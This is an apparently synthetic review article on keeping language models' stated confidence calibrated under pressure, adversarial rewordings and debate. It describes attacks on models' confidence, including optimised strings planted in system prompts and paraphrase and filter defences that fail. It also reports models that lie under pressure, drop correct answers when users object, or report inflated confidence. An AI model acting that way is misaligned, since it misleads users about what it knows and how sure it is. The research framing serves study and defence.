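# Training language models to keep their confidence calibrated under adversarial and pressured questions

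## Confidence, calibration and pressure

A language model can give a confidence with its answer, meaning a probability that the answer is right. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Training can bring a model close to this on ordinary questions. But its confidence may change when users demand a straight answer, give misleading hints, or insist that a correct answer is wrong, even though they have told it nothing new about the question. One proposed protection is a late stage of training on such prompts.

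Suppose a model is asked "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" and its best answer is 1869, which is correct. Suppose also that it is right seven times in ten on questions where it has a similar amount of information. A calibrated model answers 1869 and reports 70% confidence when asked without pressure.

Now the user adds "do not hedge, I need a definite answer", which is a request about style. The model can drop every "perhaps" and reply with only the year, but if it reports its confidence, it should still say 70%, because the user's request is not evidence about when the canal opened.

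In the third version the user reads the answer and writes "I am sure you are wrong". The user has offered no other date, no source and no argument, so the model should keep both the 1869 and the 70%. (If users objected mainly when the model was in fact wrong, the objection would itself carry information. The example assumes that they object regardless.)

A user who pasted in an encyclopedia entry on the canal would be supplying evidence, and the model should take it into account. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) base their experiments on the difference between pressure messages, which assert disagreement without new information, and evidence messages, which supply new information. A neutral question is the plain version of a question, and a pressured question is the same question with a demand for certainty, a misleading hint or unsupported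 disagreement added.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The percentage the model writes is its verbal confidence. This matters most to ordinary users because they see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Without such a request, readers can learn little about the model's confidence from the text. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

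A researcher with access to the model's internal numbers can instead read the probability of the words it generated. For a question $q$ and an answer made of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, one multiplies together the probability of each token given everything before it:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid q)=P(a_1\mid q)\cdot P(a_2\mid q,a_1)\cdots P(a_T\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{T-1}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers very small scores, so researchers usually take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a length-corrected score of 0.6.

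A third source is the model's own true/false judgement. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)". They called this P(True). With worked examples in the prompt, their largest model judged its own answers with reasonable calibration. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly sat near 50%. (Researchers also sample a question many times and count how often the answers agree, or fit a "probe", a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity.)

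These numbers can disagree because they measure different things. The token probability is the chance that the model writes those exact words at that point in the text. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer, yet they split the probability between them. The probability also depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and changed only the text before them, so the answers' accuracy stayed the same. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

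A stated percentage is more generated text, and it need not agree with the rest of the model's computation. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) searched three open models for a direction of activity that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to report it. That seems plausible, though a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

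No source of confidence estimates is the best calibrated in every setting. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated than token probability on exam questions in African languages, but about as well calibrated in English.

### Measuring calibration

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p.$$

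Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single wrong answer at 70% confidence does not show that a model is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model gets about three in ten of those answers wrong.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_m$:

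$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 60 are right. The first bin is off by 20 points and the second by nothing:

$$\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.70-0.90|+\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60-0.60|=0.10,$$

or 10 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the sign of the error, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Across its eleven models, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus one for answers at exactly 100%, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used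 ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Small differences in ECE between papers may come only from different binning.

The Brier score, after Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

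Lower scores are better, and a model minimizes its expected score by reporting the true probability, so the formula can also serve as a training reward.

Discrimination is the remaining quantity. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half:

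$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-}).$$

A random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could lower every confidence by 20 points and keep the same AUROC.

All of these are necessary because ECE is easy to cheat. The model in the example was right 130 times out of 200. If it had reported 65% confidence for every answer, all the answers would fall in one bin, confidence would equal accuracy, and the ECE would be zero. The table compares these constant reports with the model's original ones and with those of an invented model that has the same accuracy and reports higher confidence on its stronger answers.

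| Reported confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers (70 right), 60% on 100 (60 right) | 65% | 10 points | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% on all 200 answers (130 right) | 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 95% on 100 answers (95 right), 35% on 100 (35 right) | 65% | 0 | 0.138 | 0.83 |

The middle model's constant confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this as a degenerate case of calibration. The Brier score separates the middle model from the bottom one, but it also ranks the middle model above the top one, because the top model's overconfidence worsens its score more than its slight ability to rank answers improves it. Only the AUROC shows directly that the constant confidence carries no information.

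### Wrong, changed, miscalibrated or insincere

Discussions of models under pressure tend to conflate four things. One is factual error. A model can give a wrong answer with reasonable confidence, and the error may have nothing to do with pressure.

Changing an answer can be an improvement, so a metric that penalizes every change would give its best score to a model that never corrects its mistakes. Ma and colleagues use "unsupported-yielding" for a model that abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information, and "rational-updating" for one that corrects a wrong answer when shown evidence. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, likewise separate justified corrections from unjustified changes after "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!".

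Miscalibrated confidence can be detected only over many answers, and it is a separate problem from changing answers. A model could keep every answer despite all objections, report 99% confidence throughout, and still be miscalibrated.

The last of the four is asserting what the model itself takes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this by asking about the same fact in two ways. Neutral questions, asked several times, establish the model's belief, which here means only the answer it gives consistently. A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to say otherwise, such as a request for a misleading press statement. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, while a false belief counts as an inaccuracy. Ten models from early 2025 or earlier lied on between 27% and 63% of the examples.

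Suppose the model in the Suez example switches to 1867 after the objection. The new answer is wrong, but it is harder to tell whether it is also insincere. Even if the model still answers 1869 in a fresh conversation, the objection could have changed what it treats as true in this one. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence for a similar reason, since those might change the belief they were trying to hold fixed.

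### How training enters, and two ways it can fail

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example prompts paired with the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from human preferences. Training on human preferences this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In adversarial training, developers find or write inputs on which the model fails, then train it to behave correctly on them. An adversarial stage is a late phase of adversarial training that uses questions chosen or written to make the model's answers wrong or its confidence miscalibrated.

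The stages after pretraining often damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even where accuracy improves. This damage is sometimes easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature (a setting that flattens all the token probabilities) to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Their result applies to token probabilities and doesn't show that the percentages a model writes out would also be calibrated.

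Two failures matter most for an adversarial training stage. The one it should prevent is collapse under pressure, where confidence that tracked accuracy on neutral questions stops tracking it on pressured ones. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trivia questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities rose from about 6 points to 26. The model had become overconfident, and far more of its answers had changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

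Whether calibration appears to collapse under pressure can depend on how confidence is measured. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared several measures on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, before and after the user proposed a wrong answer. The ECE of token probability rose from 23 points to 41, while that of P(True) barely changed, from 22 to 20. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 50 to 38, but the model remained underconfident, with its average stated confidence about 30 points below its accuracy both before and after.

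Training can reduce the spread of a model's confidence until it reports nearly the same confidence for every question. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports a mild case. With few labelled examples, training on correctness labels alone still produced a low ECE, but its AUROC was worse than when the model was first trained on the agreement among its own answers, probably because the model had learned little beyond its average accuracy. Some models have hardly any spread even before such training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

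Adversarial training could stop a model's confidence from collapsing under pressure by making it report the same confidence for every answer. If training rewards a model for keeping its confidence steady when users push back, a model that always reports 65% earns the full reward. If its accuracy is also 65% on both neutral and pressured questions, its ECE is zero on both, and only the AUROC shows that its confidence no longer distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

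## Testing what pressure does to a model's confidence

To test whether a model's confidence falls under pressure, researchers take questions with known answers and ask the model each one twice, once neutrally and once with pressure added. If the pressure carries no information about the answers, any difference between the two runs comes from the pressure or from chance.

### The paired test

The researcher needs to record answers and confidence separately. The model's two answers to each question fall into one of four groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. The researcher measures calibration in each run against the answers the model gave in that run.

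Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 neutral questions right, with an average confidence of 70%. Under pressure, it changes 20 of its right answers to wrong ones and its average confidence falls to 50%, which still matches its accuracy. A second model starts with the same accuracy and confidence. Under pressure, it keeps every answer but its average confidence rises to 95%, so it is now overconfident by 25 points. A test has to measure both answer changes and calibration to catch both failures.

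In a conversation, the first turn can serve as the neutral run and the second as the pressured one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn. They apply the usual formula to only the answers given at turn $T$ and call the result ECE@$T$. Pooling the turns can hide the damage. For one model in their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the pooled ECE was 9 points, while the second turn alone had an ECE of 26. (Figures for later turns need some care. Zhang and colleagues ended each conversation once the model gave up its first answer, so the third turn covers only the conversations in which it had held out through the second.)

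Models also change their answers without pressure, because their output is partly random. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, a question with two options, then hid its choice and asked again without giving it any advice. Their averages imply that it switched about 12% of the time. Without such a control, researchers would attribute those changes to pressure.

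### Kinds of pressure

The experiments below use five kinds of pressure. The Suez Canal example showed two of them, a demand for certainty and unsupported disagreement. Persuasion adds arguments for a wrong date such as 1867, perhaps over several messages, using appeals to authority, appeals to emotion, or invented statistics. In a debate, another model argues the opposite side. A small rewording of the question, such as a typo or a synonym, puts no social pressure on the model, but it belongs in the same test because it also leaves the right answer unchanged.

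Persuasion and debate make it hard to separate pressure from evidence. A model that can't check an invented statistic may be reasonable to lower its confidence a little. Demands for certainty, bare disagreement and rewordings are clearer tests, since none of them should change a well-calibrated model's confidence.

### Small rewordings

Obadinma and Zhu's NeurIPS paper, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), contains the most detailed tests of rewordings. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three datasets: MedMCQA (medical exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps). They asked for confidence in four ways. The model gave an answer and a percentage directly, reasoned before giving them, gave a percentage for each step of its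 reasoning, or answered several times so the researchers could average the results.

An automated search then tried small changes to each question and kept the ones that lowered the model's stated confidence while leaving the meaning much the same. Because the search looked only for drops in confidence, its results are close to a worst case for drops and don't measure the effect of an ordinary typo.

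One version of the search, which used random synonyms, word swaps and deletions, lowered average confidence by 7.6 points across both models. Confidence didn't fall on most questions, but where it did, the average drop was about 18 points. The answers were less stable than the confidence. The search changed 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, which were larger and newer, lost 4 to 7 points of confidence on average, and 13% to 27% of their right answers changed.

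The paper's most extreme figures come from very few answers. When Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering, typos changed every TruthfulQA answer it had originally got right. But the percentages for right answers in that setting are all multiples of one seventh, which implies that only seven of the 200 original answers were right.

Llama-3-8B's confidence fell more when it was expressed in the less overconfident form. On TruthfulQA, the random word changes lowered its average confidence from 61% to 50% when it gave a percentage for each step, but only from 87% to 83% when it gave a percentage directly. Improving calibration on neutral questions therefore doesn't automatically make confidence harder to change.

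Rewordings had little effect on average confidence when nobody had selected them for that purpose. Obadinma and Zhu tested film-review sentences that other researchers had altered to cause classification mistakes, and average confidence fell by at most 5 points. In the clearest case, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 62% to 42% while its average confidence fell only from 74% to 71%, so its overconfidence grew from 12 points to 29. In another test, they deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting level, although the answers changed more and more often. The models' stated confidence apparently depended little on whether they could still read the question.

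A fall in confidence can also improve calibration if the model was already overconfident. Obadinma and Zhu compared the ECE of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B before and after two kinds of attack, for every dataset and way of asking. ECE rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o but in only 10 of 24 for Llama-3-70B. The largest rise for GPT-4o was from 10 to 23 points, on medical questions, while its ECE mostly fell on StrategyQA. The falls in confidence above show that a model's confidence is easy to change, but only the ECE comparisons show whether the change made calibration worse.

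### Planted text and failed defences

In another attack, Obadinma and Zhu used a search to assemble a string of words that lowered confidence on many questions at once. They added this string to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The largest fall in average confidence was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B with one combination of dataset and way of asking. Averaged over all twelve combinations, the attack lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by about 10 points and GPT-3.5's by less than 2.

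A control that used randomly chosen words about uncertainty hardly changed either model's average confidence. But it changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's right answers, compared with 56% for the optimised string. The optimisation is therefore not needed to explain most of those changes, since Llama-3-8B gave different answers when almost anything was added to its instructions.

They then took several defences that developers use against malicious prompts and tried them on a version of the attack that reads like natural language. One defence has another model paraphrase the instructions to try to break up the planted text. Even when the instructions were clean, paraphrasing them raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on StrategyQA by 25 points. Another defence makes random character changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the responses. It changed the reported confidence on more than 70%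 of clean prompts, though often by only a few points.

Filters did little better. A filter that rejects improbable text caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts in eight of nine settings. It worked against the cruder attack, which plants an unnatural jumble of words, and caught at least 86% of those prompts. GPT-4, used as a filter for GPT-3.5, missed most of the harmful prompts and in one setting rejected 19% of the clean ones. Obadinma and Zhu also had the model answer first and rate the answer in a separate step, but this gave no consistent protection either.

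All of these defences work on the prompt and leave the model unchanged. They also have no obvious use against a user who simply disagrees, because a message like "I am sure you are wrong" has nothing hidden in it.

### Demands for certainty

In an appendix to the same paper, Obadinma and Zhu come closest to testing a demand for certainty. They added one of twelve phrases to the user's question. Some stated a level of confidence, such as "I'm 100% Confident". Others asked for a low, moderate or high score, or told the model to be overconfident.

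The phrases moved confidence much more than the rewordings did. Decreases in average confidence were 21.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 26.8 for GPT-3.5, while increases were only 6.7 and 6.5 points. When the models gave percentages directly, Llama-3-8B started at 87% and GPT-3.5 at about 95%, so they had little room to go up. The small increases therefore don't show that the models resisted requests for high confidence.

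| Phrase added to the question | Llama-3-8B, asked directly | GPT-3.5, asked directly | GPT-3.5, percentage for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (approximate starting level) | 87% | 95% | 69% |
| "I'm 100% Confident" | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| "Please provide a low confidence score" | 26% | 32% | 26% |

GPT-3.5 gave lower confidence when it rated each step (last column), which left room for its confidence to rise. The claim of 100% confidence then raised its average by 28 points.

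The appendix doesn't report calibration, but its other figures give a rough lower bound on Llama-3-8B's overconfidence. They imply that the model originally got 87 of 200 questions right, so its average confidence of 87% was already about 43 points too high. With "I'm 100% Confident" in the prompt, 24 of those right answers changed, along with 36 of the wrong ones. Even if all 36 became right, the model would have had only 99 right answers at an average confidence of 98%, making it at least 49 points overconfident.

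These phrases are more direct than most real requests. A user who writes "do not hedge" doesn't mention a percentage, and a model might drop its qualifiers without raising the number. When the request for a low score was in the system prompt, it brought Llama-3-8B's confidence down to 37% and GPT-3.5's to 66%, a weaker effect than when it was in the user's question. Still, the appendix does show that these models changed their stated confidence when a user told them to.

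### Disagreement and persuasion

Zhang and colleagues tried to talk Llama 3.1 8B out of its answers with a single message, drawn at random from a set that used various persuasive strategies. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token probabilities rose by about 20 points on trivia questions (TriviaQA), by 14 points on science questions (SciQ), and by 10 points on questions from real web searches (Natural Questions).

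In 23.7% of the conversations where the model's confidence rose, its answer changed from right to wrong. A user who took the rise as a sign that the model had improved its answer would have been misled in those cases.

The damage isn't confined to token probabilities. In a wider comparison of three small models, Zhang and colleagues also asked for confidence in words. Its ECE, in points, changed as follows from the first turn to the second:

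| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 to 42 | 15 to 32 | 42 to 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 to 58 | 20 to 35 | 34 to 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 to 31 | 15 to 20 | 48 to 47 |

Gemma 2 changed least, though on Natural Questions its stated confidence was so poorly calibrated at the start that there was little left to lose. The Qwen2.5-7B row conflicts with Tran's result for the same model, in which the ECE of stated confidence fell after the user proposed a wrong answer. The two experiments used different prompts and different kinds of pushback, and I would hesitate to treat either as typical of the model. Averaging over all the confidence measures they compared, Zhang and colleagues found rises of about 10 points for Llama and Qwen and 3 for Gemma. (They also trained a separate estimator as a remedy, which kept ECE below 10 points at each turn.)

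Kumaran and colleagues looked more closely at how a model responds to disagreement. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two options, adjusted to improve calibration. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed, disagreed or given no visible answer. They had invented this second model, so they could set its advice and accuracy as they liked. They showed Gemma its own first answer in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half.

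Because the adviser's accuracy is known, one can work out how much the advice should count. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first choice and $a$ the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{first choice right}\mid\text{advice})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}.$$

With $p=0.8$ and $a=0.7$, this comes to $0.24/0.38$, or about 63%. The model should lower its confidence by 17 points but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own choice ($p < a$).

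Gemma switched far too readily when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching makes sense if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the purest case of pressure in the experiment, because an adviser that is right half the time on a two-way choice gives no information when it disagrees. Gemma still tended to switch its answer unless its confidence was above 77%. Across all the accuracies, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice. The ratio was only 1.10 after supporting advice, so Gemma wasn't simply deferring to the adviser.

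Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it. It switched in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. In the cases where the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 39% and 85%. Even when no advice was shown, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it to 21 points above the level that Bayes' rule supports.

Copying might explain this, so the researchers tried an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The model was therefore still reading the question. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also clung to visible answers, and GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight as well. (The researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because they had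 no access to its token probabilities.)

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its first answer, so both tendencies operate at once. When Gemma saw its own answer and then opposing advice, it ended up overconfident by 9 points on average. This error was smaller than the error from either tendency alone, but only because the two partly offset each other. Removing only one of them, for example by training a model to ignore criticism, could make calibration worse.

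Zhang and colleagues found overconfidence after pushback, while Kumaran and colleagues found a loss of confidence, partly because they measured confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked the option the model chose first, even if it later switched, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in the model's current answer. If a model's confidence in its first choice on a two-option question falls from 80% to 20%, its confidence in the other option is 80%. The model has been too quick to doubt its first answer, and if that answer was right, it is now badly overconfident in the new one. A paired test should record confidence in both the first answer and the current one.

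### When asking for confidence changes the result

Asking a model for its confidence during a conversation can affect whether it changes its answer under pressure. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and whether a text was hateful. They followed each question with up to four persuasive messages, written by GPT-4o, that argued for the wrong answer. After each message, they used a separate yes-or-no prompt to check whether the model had changed its answer, and left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence the next turn.

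In Huang and colleagues' baseline condition, the share of questions that models changed from right to wrong ranged from about 28% for GPT-4o-mini to about 97% for Llama 3.2-3B. They then repeated the experiment and asked the models to score their confidence from 0 to 5 when they answered. People who express an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more firmly, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same is true of language models.

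Asking models for a confidence score lowered their resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 19 points. The most extreme case was Qwen 2.5-7B on hateful text, where the share of questions on which it resisted persuasion fell from 61% to 5%. But resistance rose for Llama 3.2-3B on all three datasets and for Mistral 7B on two, including a 36-point rise for Mistral on general facts in the baseline condition. Neither effect has a tested explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or that producing a score may interfere with the main task.

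Before a model gave in to pressure, its confidence score usually fell over several turns, from an average of 4.2 out of 5. Models that held out kept high scores throughout. Falling confidence might therefore be a warning that a model is about to change its answer.

The paired test works best when the researcher asks for the model's confidence in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. A request in the main conversation becomes part of the treatment, so the neutral run needs the same request for a fair comparison.

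### Debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested models' confidence under sustained opposition. Ten models took part in 60 policy debates with opening, rebuttal and closing speeches. After every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Confidence on policy questions can't be checked against an answer key, but a debate has one winner, so the two sides' stated probabilities of winning should add up to about 100%. Instead, confidence averaged 72.9% per side after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

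A strong model debating a weak one could reasonably start out more than 50% confident of winning, though its opponent should then start below 50%. To remove differences in ability, Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% over the debate. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed most of the error, but average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

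This is evidence about a model's belief that it will win an argument, which isn't the same as confidence in a factual answer. The models were also assigned a side and argued for it in three speeches. The drift resembles what Kumaran and colleagues saw when Gemma could read its earlier answer, and the cause may be similar. A position may look stronger to a model when the transcript is full of its own arguments for it. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

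### Which way each pressure pushes

In these results, whether pressure makes a model overconfident or underconfident depends on what the user does and on which answer the confidence refers to.

| Pressure | Effect on confidence | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request for high confidence | Inflates it, up to the ceiling | Changes some, more in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-3.5 |
| Request for low confidence | Deflates it sharply | Changes some |
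| Rewording selected to lower confidence | Deflates it modestly | Changes many, especially wrong ones |
| Rewording selected to cause mistakes | Leaves it nearly unchanged, so overconfidence can grow | Makes more of them wrong |
| Opposing advice | Deflates confidence in the first answer too far | Changes many, but fewer if the first answer is visible |
| Persuasive message | Often leaves the model overconfident in its current answer | Changes more from right to wrong than the reverse |
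| Debate | Inflates confidence in winning | Not measured, because sides are fixed |

The two rows on disagreement are the most awkward for training. A model that learned never to lower its confidence under criticism would avoid the excessive doubt that Kumaran and colleagues measured, but it would also ignore good corrections and keep the inflated confidence that comes from seeing its own earlier answer.

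These effect sizes apply to the models tested, many of which are too old or too small to represent current ones. Most of Obadinma and Zhu's results, including all of those on demands for certainty, come from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Kumaran and colleagues did most of their analysis on one with 12 billion. GPT-4o, o1-preview and some of the debaters, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the stronger models of their time, but they also date from early 2025 or before.

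Newer models may well resist pressure better, but larger models don't always. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5-7B resisted on 49% of questions in the baseline condition, while the 72-billion-parameter version resisted on only 33%.

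## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

A model must be calibrated on neutral questions before researchers can test whether it stays calibrated under pressure. In ordinary post-training, rewards usually don't depend on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding a penalty for miscalibrated confidence to the reward, which works well on the kinds of questions used in training.

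### Why post-training makes models overconfident

In the most common form of reinforcement learning for maths and factual questions, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake. If the model also states its confidence as a percentage, the same answer earns the same reward whether the model says 60% or 100%. This reward trains only for accuracy, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will make models overconfident.

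Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews two explanations. The reward models that stand in for human raters tend to score confident replies more highly, whether or not those replies are correct. Optimising for the preferred answer can also take probability away from other plausible answers.

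Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then measured the damage in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice exam questions in three ways. One run used the base model, which had only been through pretraining. Another used the instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the last put the question in the chat format that separates a user's turn from the model's. The averages over the six models were:

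| Version | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 6 points |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 19 points |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 73% | 22 points |

Most of the loss of calibration therefore came from the training, and the chat format added a little. The effect varied widely between models. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6 points to 11 in the larger Llama model, but from 6 to 42 in the smallest Gemma.

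Stated percentages were worse calibrated throughout. Their ECE averaged 39 points for the base models and 61 for the instruction-tuned ones in the chat format. These figures are so high partly because the researchers asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options, three of which were always wrong. A model that expresses high confidence in any option it is shown therefore scores very badly.

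### More confidence in its own answers

The same experiments tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. The researchers placed one of a question's answer options in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For percentages, the wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which may explain part of the difference. Calibration was also worse, with expected calibration error (ECE) 10 to 26 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

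Because the researchers inserted every option in turn, the model hadn't chosen most of "its own" answers. Their position in the conversation was enough to raise its confidence. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma became too confident in its first answer when it could see that answer. Simple deference to users would produce the opposite effect, although the users in this test only supplied an answer and didn't insist on it.

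Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This requires no training and reduces the overconfidence, but it does not remove the cause.

### How rewarding correctness concentrates probability

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of the correctness reward. For a question $x$, let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the response $y$, and let $\mathcal{Y}^{+}$ be the set of correct responses. The expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

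$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^{+}}\pi(y\mid x).$$

This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of possible distributions, where a single correct response has probability 1. A model that divides its probability between two correct responses also earns the full reward, so the objective allows this concentration but doesn't require it. They conclude that every optimal model concentrates its probability in this way unless training also rewards variety, which is slightly too strong.

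A model that is certain of a right answer isn't overconfident, but Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that the extreme probabilities it learns in training carry over to similar questions, where the same response may be wrong.

The pull towards one answer is easier to see when the model is uncertain. Suppose it can't tell apart a set of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If it gives answer A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

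$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a standard method that samples several responses to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

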